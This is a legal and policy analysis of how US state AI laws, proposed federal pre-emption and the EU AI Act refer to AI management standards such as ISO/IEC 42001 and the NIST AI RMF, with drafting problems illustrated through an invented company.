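The US Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that the Due Process Clause bars a state from punishing someone under a law so unclear that ordinary people must guess at its meaning. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it said courts are more lenient with economic rules and civil penalties, since a business can study the rules in advance and ask the regulator about them. Large frontier developers have the lawyers to do this, and the penalties in the three state laws are civil, so a vagueness challenge would be harder to win than Agnew's.

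ISO/IEC 42001 should be clear enough to give companies fair notice of what they must do. Some of its clauses are loose, such as the duty to keep improving the management system, but most require a company to do something that an inspector can look for. Companies would write their own risk limits, which is a reason to doubt whether the law would achieve much. But a company that ignored its own written limits could hardly claim that it did not know them.

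A law requiring companies to comply with the NIST AI RMF would be hard to defend against a vagueness challenge. NIST lets users choose among the framework's 72 outcomes, so a company could not tell how many it had to achieve. A sympathetic judge might uphold the requirement by reading it as a duty to make a documented, good-faith effort to use the framework. That reading would give companies fair notice but leave the state with little to enforce.

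When OSHA incorporates a private standard, only provisions with "shall" or other mandatory language become law. Under that rule, a statute that incorporated the NIST framework or a guidance text such as ISO/IEC 23894 would impose no duties. ASSP, a professional body for safety specialists, points out that "should" provisions are often best practice and important to employees' safety. A legislature that wants to make a recommendation compulsory has to write the duty into the statute.

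### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

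A duty to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 is less open to this objection than a written-protocol law. Most of the standard governs conduct, and a company can keep the records private. The state laws require developers to publish their views on how dangerous their models could be. Those laws still have a fair defence, because an assessment of whether a model could help someone make nerve agents is closer to a product safety report than to a position on hate speech.

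Keeping the records private would not remove all legal risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court found that California probably could not make online businesses assess whether children might encounter harmful content and plan to reduce that risk. A developer could argue that ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessments are similar, particularly if an attorney general used them to press for changes in what a chatbot says about politics. xAI has already made a broader First Amendment claim in its suit against Colorado's AI act, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). A statute that limited the duties under ISO/IEC 42001 and the other two standards to catastrophic risk would avoid most of the difficulty.

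### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law when it regulates a subject within its powers, but it has not done so for frontier AI safety. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

The president then tried to act alone through Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The task force planned to argue that state laws are illegal, interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. But Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI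 Litigation Task Force* points out that creating a task force displaces no state law. To displace one, the administration must find a statute or constitutional provision that overrides it, and then win in court.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would pre-empt some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no authority to pre-empt them. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) cited no court ruling on either the task force's arguments or the Commission's theory.

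An interstate commerce challenge to an ISO mandate would probably be weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California rule on pork sales even though it affected farms in other states. A requirement to follow an international standard would be easier to defend than most state rules, because a company could use the same system in every state and country.

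Congress is the larger threat to a state mandate. In March 2026 the White House asked it to provide that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A state requirement to follow ISO/IEC 42001 when training a model would almost certainly have counted as such a law.

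The same pair introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and obey a frontier AI framework, much as the states do. It names no standard and would only require developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and methods. But it would order a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for the frameworks by regulation and review them every year. That official could plausibly copy parts of ISO/IEC 42001 into these requirements after public comment. This would be a safer way to keep up with ISO's revisions than adopting them automatically, because a federal official would decide on each change.

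In return, section 9 would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas of frontier risk that the Act covers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Rep. Trahan's office. These areas are risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A state that required accredited ISO certification would be requiring a third-party audit, so the bill would probably block it. A bare duty to conform to a standard might survive if a court found that it fell outside all three areas, but a legislature would be unwise to rely on that.

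Trahan changed her position on 19 November and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal Act would survive. She has not released the full text. An ISO mandate would be hard to compare with a federal minimum because it might be stricter on internal audits but weaker on dangerous capabilities, and it is unclear who would decide whether it was "more protective" overall.

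As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress. That makes a broad ban on state laws less likely, but a federal floor is still possible.

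Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thinks Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep subjects such as fraud and children's safety, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He objects to freezing state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

### Policies that favour international standards

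Federal policy would give an agency reason to choose ISO/IEC 42001 over the NIST AI RMF. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA), federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Act's definition of technical standards includes "related management systems practices", so ISO/IEC 42001 seems to qualify. The NIST AI RMF is a government text, although NIST consulted widely on it. Under Circular A-119, in which the White House budget office explains the policy, an agency should give reasons if it uses a government standard when a suitable consensus standard exists.

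Neither the Act nor the circular requires an agency to regulate, and neither applies to state legislatures. An agency could also reasonably conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable for catastrophic risk because it has no tests for dangerous capabilities.

Trade law similarly favors international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The European Union lost a dispute in 2002 because its rules for naming sardines were not based on the relevant international standard. A country that wrote its own AI management rules instead of basing them on ISO/IEC 42001 could face the same complaint.

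A government challenged under the trade agreement would have good defenses. The agreement covers rules about products and how firms make them, so it may not apply to a model that customers reach over the internet, which may count as a service. Even if the model is a product, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify its characteristics. The government could also argue that a general management standard is an ineffective way to prevent a biological attack. Private companies can't use the agreement to overturn a state law in a US court, because Congress reserved such suits for the federal government. The trade rule is mildly helpful to a legislature that wants to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

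### Two clauses in court

Suppose one state enacts "A large frontier developer shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in developing and releasing its frontier models", and another enacts "A large frontier developer shall be in compliance with the NIST AI RMF." Each state's attorney general sues Fenwick AI, the invented company from earlier examples, after it releases a much more capable model without a new risk assessment.

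In the first state, the attorney general can cite clause 8, which requires a new assessment after a significant change. Fenwick might argue that a private committee wrote the rule, but the legislature adopted a text that already existed, and ISO can't change the rule. Fenwick might also object that companies have to pay for the standard, but it bought a copy years ago when it sought its certificate. Its best defense would be to dispute the facts, for instance by arguing that the change was not significant.

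In the second state, Fenwick would first argue that the clause doesn't say which version of the framework applies. The state should have specified version 1.0 if it meant that one, and reading the clause to mean the current version would let federal officials change the company's duties by editing a web page. Fenwick would then produce a document showing that it had selected 40 of the 72 outcomes, as NIST permits, and left out the ones on reassessing risks. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the statute made a voluntary framework compulsory in a particular way it never described. The judge might strike the clause down, but would more likely read it so narrowly that Fenwick won.

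The ISO clause would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge, mainly because the standard uses "shall" and the statute specifies the edition by year. But specifying the edition could cause a problem later. When ISO replaces an edition, certification bodies normally stop certifying against the old one after a transition of a few years. Certificates for the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, lapsed in October 2025 for this reason. A statute that required a certificate for the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could eventually require one that no certification body issues. The legislature could avoid this by requiring conformity rather than a certificate, and letting an agency approve newer editions by rule.

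The second state could fix its NIST clause by writing the relevant outcomes into the statute as duties. The Kansas court that Vallée quoted gave the same advice about the electrical code, saying that legislators who want a private rule to be law should copy it into a bill and vote on it. Legislators can copy NIST's text without permission, but they would need a licence to copy ISO's.

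## What happened to the US AI laws that named a standard?

Legislatures in Colorado, Virginia, Texas and Montana have passed AI bills that name a NIST framework or an ISO standard. The bills covered ordinary uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or running a power plant, not frontier models. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Virginia's governor vetoed its bill. The Texas and Montana provisions are in force. None of the four bills ordered a company to comply with a standard.

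### Colorado's two references to standards

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Governor Jared Polis signed that May, is the most detailed of the four. It covered AI systems that are a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It required developers and deployers, which use the systems, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of traits such as race, age or disability.

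A deployer also had to run a risk-management programme, unless it had fewer than 50 employees and met some other conditions. The programme had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act's own requirements. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data. Of the five ways a law can treat a standard, the Act used the one that requires businesses to consider it. A deployer could depart from the NIST AI RMF if its programme was still reasonable for a business like its own.

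The second reference gave developers as well as deployers a defence if the attorney general sued. The firm had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation itself, through user feedback, red teaming or an internal review, and that it was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It could rely on an equivalent or designated framework instead.

The Colorado Act's defence required a firm both to cure its violation and to adhere to a framework, although Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI*, a law firm's summary, describes these as alternatives. Even a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore had no defence if it never noticed its own violation. The defence also worked only against the attorney general, so it would not have helped an employer sued by a rejected applicant under existing discrimination law. Another law firm's note, Shook,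 Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, overstates the defence by counting it among the Act's "strong safe harbors".

### Delays, a lawsuit and a replacement

From the day he signed the Act, Polis worried about a patchwork of state rules and disliked that the Act regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts what followed. In May 2025 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other politicians unsuccessfully asked the legislature to delay the Act's start date from 1 February 2026 to January 2027. Polis then called a special session for August. Legislators introduced a bill that would have replaced most of the Act with lighter transparency duties, but they only moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

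In December 2025, President Trump's executive order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's Act for criticism. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court to stop him enforcing the Act. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

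Weiser, who had called the Act "really problematic" the previous summer, agreed to a pause. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred him from enforcing the Act over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session.

The legislature passed a replacement within three weeks. Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a law about notices and individual rights. A company must tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and they can ask to have wrong data corrected and the decision reviewed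 by a human. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. It replaces the old defence with a right to cure a violation within 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, and that right expires in 2030. In the terms used here, Colorado moved from considering and rewarding standards to leaving them out.

The lawsuit is still open. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to ask for its injunction, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* listed no such request by mid-November. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October. Until the court decides, the April order also protects firms from enforcement of the new law.

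### Did anyone object to the standards?

The people who attacked Colorado's Act mostly objected to things other than its references to NIST and ISO. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) sorts xAI's claims into four constitutional theories: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The terms xAI called vague included "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination", which are definitions unrelated to NIST or ISO. xAI also stated that only the Act's duties on developers were at issue, which left out the risk-management programme required of deployers.

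The Justice Department came closer. In its complaint, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it argued that the Act made deployers monitor their systems' results, assess the risk of unlawful disparities and take corrective action, and so pushed them to adjust outputs by race or sex. A risk-management programme consists of those three activities. But the department objected to the programme's purpose, which Colorado's legislators had chosen, and it would presumably have objected just as much if the Act had not mentioned ISO/IEC 42001. In public it focused on the Act's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

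Industry's edits support the same conclusion. BSA, a trade association for software companies, marked up the Act in December 2024, and the markup is on the legislature's website. BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) rewrites the definitions of "developer", "high-risk" and "consequential decision", and cuts the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, but leaves both clauses on standards unchanged. Large software companies often already have risk management programmes of this kind, so a clause that rewards having one suits them.

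There is some evidence on the other side. Davis Wright Tremaine lists "burdensome risk management and governance obligations" among the things SB 26-189 removed, and Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime". Having to measure a risk management programme against two long documents is part of that burden, even if nobody blamed the documents by name. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, counts the programme among the important protections lost.

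The most likely explanation is that Colorado dropped the standards because it dropped the duties they were attached to. Without the programme, there was nothing left to measure against the NIST AI RMF, and without a duty of care, firms had much less need of a defence. The references to standards did not cause the Act to fail, though they also failed to attract enough support to save it.

Colorado firms may keep using the standards anyway. Under SB 26-189, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to fault, and they can't shift it by contract. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects this to push companies back towards governance frameworks, because each will want evidence that it took reasonable care.

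### Texas, Montana and Virginia

Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate abuses, such as building an AI system to incite suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including red teaming and internal review. Internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. Red teaming has no such condition, so the law offers only a small reward for following a framework.

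The profile is an odd choice because it is about generative AI, while HB 149 applies to AI systems in general. A landlord using scoring software that doesn't generate text would have to show substantial compliance with suggested actions on false chatbot answers and synthetic images, or find another framework.

Montana's SB 212, from 2025, mainly protects people's right to own and use computing equipment. One section covers critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system. It requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk-management policy that "considers the guidance and standards" in the latest NIST AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard on AI or another recognised framework. The duty to consider a framework is much like the one in Colorado's programme, although Montana lets the deployer write the policy after deploying the system. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies this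 requirement.

Virginia's HB 2094 resembled Colorado's Act and would have given standards the most weight of all. A high-risk AI system that conformed to the latest NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework would be "presumed to be in conformity with related requirements" of the bill. This was a true safe harbour, because the firm would not have had to find and cure a violation first. The provision also contained a basic mistake, since only an organisation, not an AI system, can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, objecting to the burden on small firms and to its "rigid framework", by which he meant the bill itself rather than NIST's document.

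| Provision | Operative words | Treatment of standards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, programme | "reasonable considering" | Order consideration | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 24-205, defence | "otherwise in compliance with" | Reward compliance | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Leave standards out | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
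| Texas HB 149, defence | "substantially complies with" | Reward compliance | In force |
| Montana SB 212, infrastructure policy | "considers the guidance and standards" | Order consideration | In force |
| Virginia HB 2094, presumption | "presumed to be in conformity" | Reward compliance | Vetoed |

### How far the comparison with frontier law goes

Colorado's political troubles are a poor guide to what would happen to a frontier law that named a standard. The Act covered any sizeable business that used AI to hire people or approve loans, and many of those had little or no compliance staff, unlike large frontier developers. Its aim was also more divisive. People disagree bitterly about what counts as discrimination and whether a state should allow efforts to redress it, but hardly anyone thinks AI should help people make nerve gas. The Justice Department's equal-protection argument would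 not apply to a law on catastrophic risk.

The four bills also don't show whether naming a standard makes AI safer, because two never applied to anyone and the Texas and Montana clauses are recent and require little.

The comparison is useful for its wording, because drafters of a frontier law would probably start from these texts and carry over their ambiguities. Those ambiguities might even get worse, because NIST's and ISO's documents are better suited to hiring software than to the risk of biological weapons.

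### Problems in the drafting

Suppose SB 24-205 had taken effect and a Denver retailer with 400 staff used AI to rank job applicants. An internal review finds that the tool marks down applicants over 50. The retailer fixes it, but the attorney general sues, arguing that the company did not take reasonable care in the months before the fix. The retailer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its hiring tools, and it raises the defence.

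The first obstacle is that the defence joined the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", so it required compliance with both, whereas the programme clause listed them as alternatives. The retailer would therefore also have to show that it complied with the NIST AI RMF, without knowing how many of the framework's outcomes were enough.

The retailer could instead argue that ISO/IEC 42001 alone qualifies as "another" recognised framework that is "substantially equivalent". That is a strained reading of "another", since the Act had just named ISO/IEC 42001. A bigger problem is that a substitute framework had to match the requirements of the Act, not those of the NIST AI RMF. The Act gave rejected applicants a statement of reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor any other general risk-management standard gives them any of these. The retailer would reply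 that the legislature must have meant only the Act's requirements on risk management. That is a sensible reading, but the text doesn't include that limit.

If a frontier law used the same phrase and required a substitute to be substantially equivalent to the ten matters in the state laws, ISO/IEC 42001 would probably fail, because it requires only half of them. Texas's HB 149, by contrast, only requires a substitute framework to be "recognized", so a very weak one might qualify, and the law does not specify who has to recognise it.

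"Latest version" clauses let someone outside the legislature change the benchmark for their own reasons, and there are doubts about whether a legislature may adopt future editions at all. Had Colorado's Act survived, NIST's removal of diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF would have changed the benchmark for a state law against discrimination, at the request of an administration that was challenging the same law in court. The Act attached "latest version" to the NIST AI RMF but cited ISO/IEC 42001 with neither a year nor those words, so a court would have had to decide whether a later edition counted. In Texas, NIST could fold the Generative AI Profile into its revised framework, and firms would then have to argue over whether the 2024 profile was still the "most recent version" that the law refers to.

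Someone would also have had to decide whether the retailer conformed. SB 24-205 did not mention certification, so the certificate would only have been evidence. The retailer would have judged its own conformity first. The attorney general could then have demanded its risk-management policy, and a court would have made the final decision, with the burden of proof on the retailer. The Act let the attorney general write rules on the defence and designate acceptable frameworks, which could have settled most of these questions in advance. But by May 2026, two years after Polis signed the Act, the rulemaking had not begun, according to the National Law Review. It would also have let the official who brings the lawsuits decide which frameworks protect companies from them.

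## How do the European Union and China tie AI law to standards?

The European Union and China both use standards to apply their AI laws, but neither requires frontier developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF. The EU's AI Act sets out duties and rewards companies that follow European standards written to match them. No such standard exists yet for the most capable models, so their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead. In China, a committee under the internet regulator wrote the test that chatbots must pass before launch.

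### Duties in the law, details in the standard

The EU has written laws this way since 1985. A law contains only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards. For example, a law might require that toys not choke small children, and a standard would describe the cylinder that testers use to decide whether a part is too small.

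Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on a particular duty. Experts from industry, universities and civil society draft it in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Under Article 40, a provider (roughly, a developer) that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards, the authorities then bear the burden of proving that the provider does not comply.

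Article 40 is a safe harbour because a provider may use its own methods instead of the listed standards, but then gets no presumption of conformity. Virginia's vetoed bill offered a similar presumption, but for standards written without reference to the bill. The EU commissions standards to fit its law, and each listed standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and no listed standard is expected (European Commission, *Article 41*, online guide to the Act). These carry the same presumption as listed standards. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The fallback prevents a private committee from holding up the law, which was one of Justice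 Sparks's concerns in the California case about mechanical codes.

### A code for the most capable models

Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The Commission's AI Office can also designate models below the EU threshold. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that about fifteen models fell between the two thresholds in May 2026.

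Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. It requires evaluations to use "standardised protocols and tools", though there is no harmonised standard for them.

A provider may therefore rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Publication could take a long time. The Commission has requested standards on ten topics, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but the ones in preparation are all for high-risk systems. Its revised request also centres on Articles 9 to 15, which do not apply to general-purpose models. The Commission can't use common specifications for these models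 without first requesting a standard, because Article 41 allows them only after a request has failed.

A code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The original Article 56(6), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The EU removed this power in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. According to the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. A provider can use an adequate code as evidence of compliance, but the authorities don't have to presume that the provider complies.

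The Commission did have a way to pressure companies during negotiations over the code. Under Article 56(9), as DATUREX reproduces it, the Commission could impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies that disliked the draft code had to consider that those rules might be worse.

### What the code requires of a developer

Independent experts prepared the code, and the AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). One of its three chapters, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk. A developer agrees in the first of that chapter's ten commitments to write, follow and update a "Safety and Security Framework". This is a written safety protocol like those in the US state laws, but the code specifies its contents in more detail.

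The developer divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards it expects to need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It also says when during development it will run quick evaluations, so that it can find dangerous abilities before the model is finished. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The US state laws cover the first three but not the fourth.

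Under the code, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The US state laws set no such condition. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code lets the developer set the criteria for acceptable risk, but the developer has to give its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. Article 55 requires the developer to mitigate the risks, so the Commission could conclude that the developer's criteria are too lax, which an ISO auditor has no power to do.

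The code also covers internal governance, where most companies' protocols were weak in 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Assurance means checking that the other arrangements work, which is the job of an internal audit department. The developer must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These governance measures cover much of what ISO/IEC 42001 would require, without referring developers to a separate standard.

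Outside evaluation was more controversial. CSIS reports that the code requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, which lets developers choose between internal and external evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

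| Matter | EU code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | The developer describes whatever thresholds it uses |
| Release | Only if the developer finds the systemic risks acceptable | Review required, but no bar on release |
| Outside evaluation | Required for models, with two exceptions | Optional in California and New York, where the developer discloses how far it uses it; Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 |
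| Publication | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the AI Office gets the framework itself | The developer publishes the framework, with redactions |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 72 hours or 15 days, depending on the state, and within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Legal force | Voluntary, as one way to show compliance with the Act | Binding |

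The code gives the regulator more information than the US state laws do, but it gives the public less, because a developer may publish only a summary, or sometimes nothing.

### Signing, or proving it another way

By August 2025 most leading Western developers had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

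A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that the company could do a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information than a signatory would.

Suppose Fenwick AI, the invented company from earlier examples, sells Fenwick 5 in Europe, declines to sign the code, and offers its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence. If the certificate's scope included the people who train the model, it would help to show that Fenwick assigns responsibilities and repeats its risk assessments. But the Commission would probably ask which capabilities would make Fenwick stop, who outside the company had tested the model, and how well Fenwick protected the weights against theft. The certificate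 wouldn't provide this information, so Fenwick would have to supply its own evidence, and the obvious way to organise it would be to go through the code point by point. The code can therefore influence what a company does even without its signature.

### Why Europe did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI, has existed since December 2023, and European bodies can adopt ISO standards in full. The Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they fit, but it asked for a new European standard because it decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are "not aligned" with the quality management system in the Act.

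The two texts differ first in how they define risk. ISO defines it in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a recruitment company might find that its software wrongly rejects some older applicants. If it considered only its own objectives, it might count the likely lawsuits and lost clients and decide that the problem is too small to fix. Under the Act, it has to start from the harm to the applicants, even if none of them complains.

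The difference between the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to overstate. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a process for assessing effects on individuals and societies, and a conscientious company could make protecting applicants one of its objectives. But the standard lets the company decide how much weight to give those effects. The Act is also imprecise, because it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without specifying a level.

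The second difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, while the Act regulates AI systems that companies put on the market. Dhiman therefore warns that tables matching clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to articles of the Act can mislead by implying that one can substitute for the other. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, concluded in 2024 that standards for the Act should focus on AI systems and on risks to people, and should be specific enough for compliance to be checked.

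The new European standard began as the draft prEN 18286. Adam Leon Smith calls the draft "home-grown" in his newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* and explains that "quality" in its title means compliance. The final version, EN 18286, covers governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It is still a management system standard, so it shares some of the limits of ISO/IEC 42001. It also gives no presumption of conformity with Article 55, because it addresses Article 17, which applies only to high-risk systems.

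ISO/IEC 42001 may become a European standard. CEN and CENELEC released it for comment in November 2025, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists publication for January 2028. Companies would get a presumption of conformity from it only if the Commission also listed the standard in the Official Journal.

The Commission's decision is useful but not decisive evidence for a US legislature. A careful regulator found ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for a law about harm to people, even for ordinary products such as hiring software. But the Commission was comparing the standard with an existing Act. A legislature writing a new law could choose duties that ISO/IEC 42001 satisfies, though those duties would do little about biological weapons.

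### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and asked for them by the end of April 2025. The committee missed the deadline. The Joint Research Centre attributed part of the delay to the difficulty of reaching consensus on what each standard should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work, Prickett reported in Compliance Week. The most important measure lets them skip the usual second vote and publish a standard once their national members approve it in the first. EN 18286 went out for comment that month, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026)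 describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act.

The first standard arrived almost three and a half years after the request. The risk management standard, which deals more directly with what makes a system safe, was further behind. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for comment only in May 2026.

By then the EU had agreed to postpone the duties that the standards were meant to explain. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The recitals give the late standards as a reason, since companies would otherwise have had to comply at greater cost and without technical guidance. They also cite delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing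 conformity. The original Act did not make the duties wait for the standards, but legislators had designed it with the standards in mind, so the delay in the standards became a good argument for postponing the duties.

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. The code was about two months late, but the Commission received it before the duties began. A few experts writing a voluntary code could move faster than a committee that needs the agreement of national standards bodies across Europe. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards, because they have to work for hospitals, banks and police forces, while the code covers a few similar companies.

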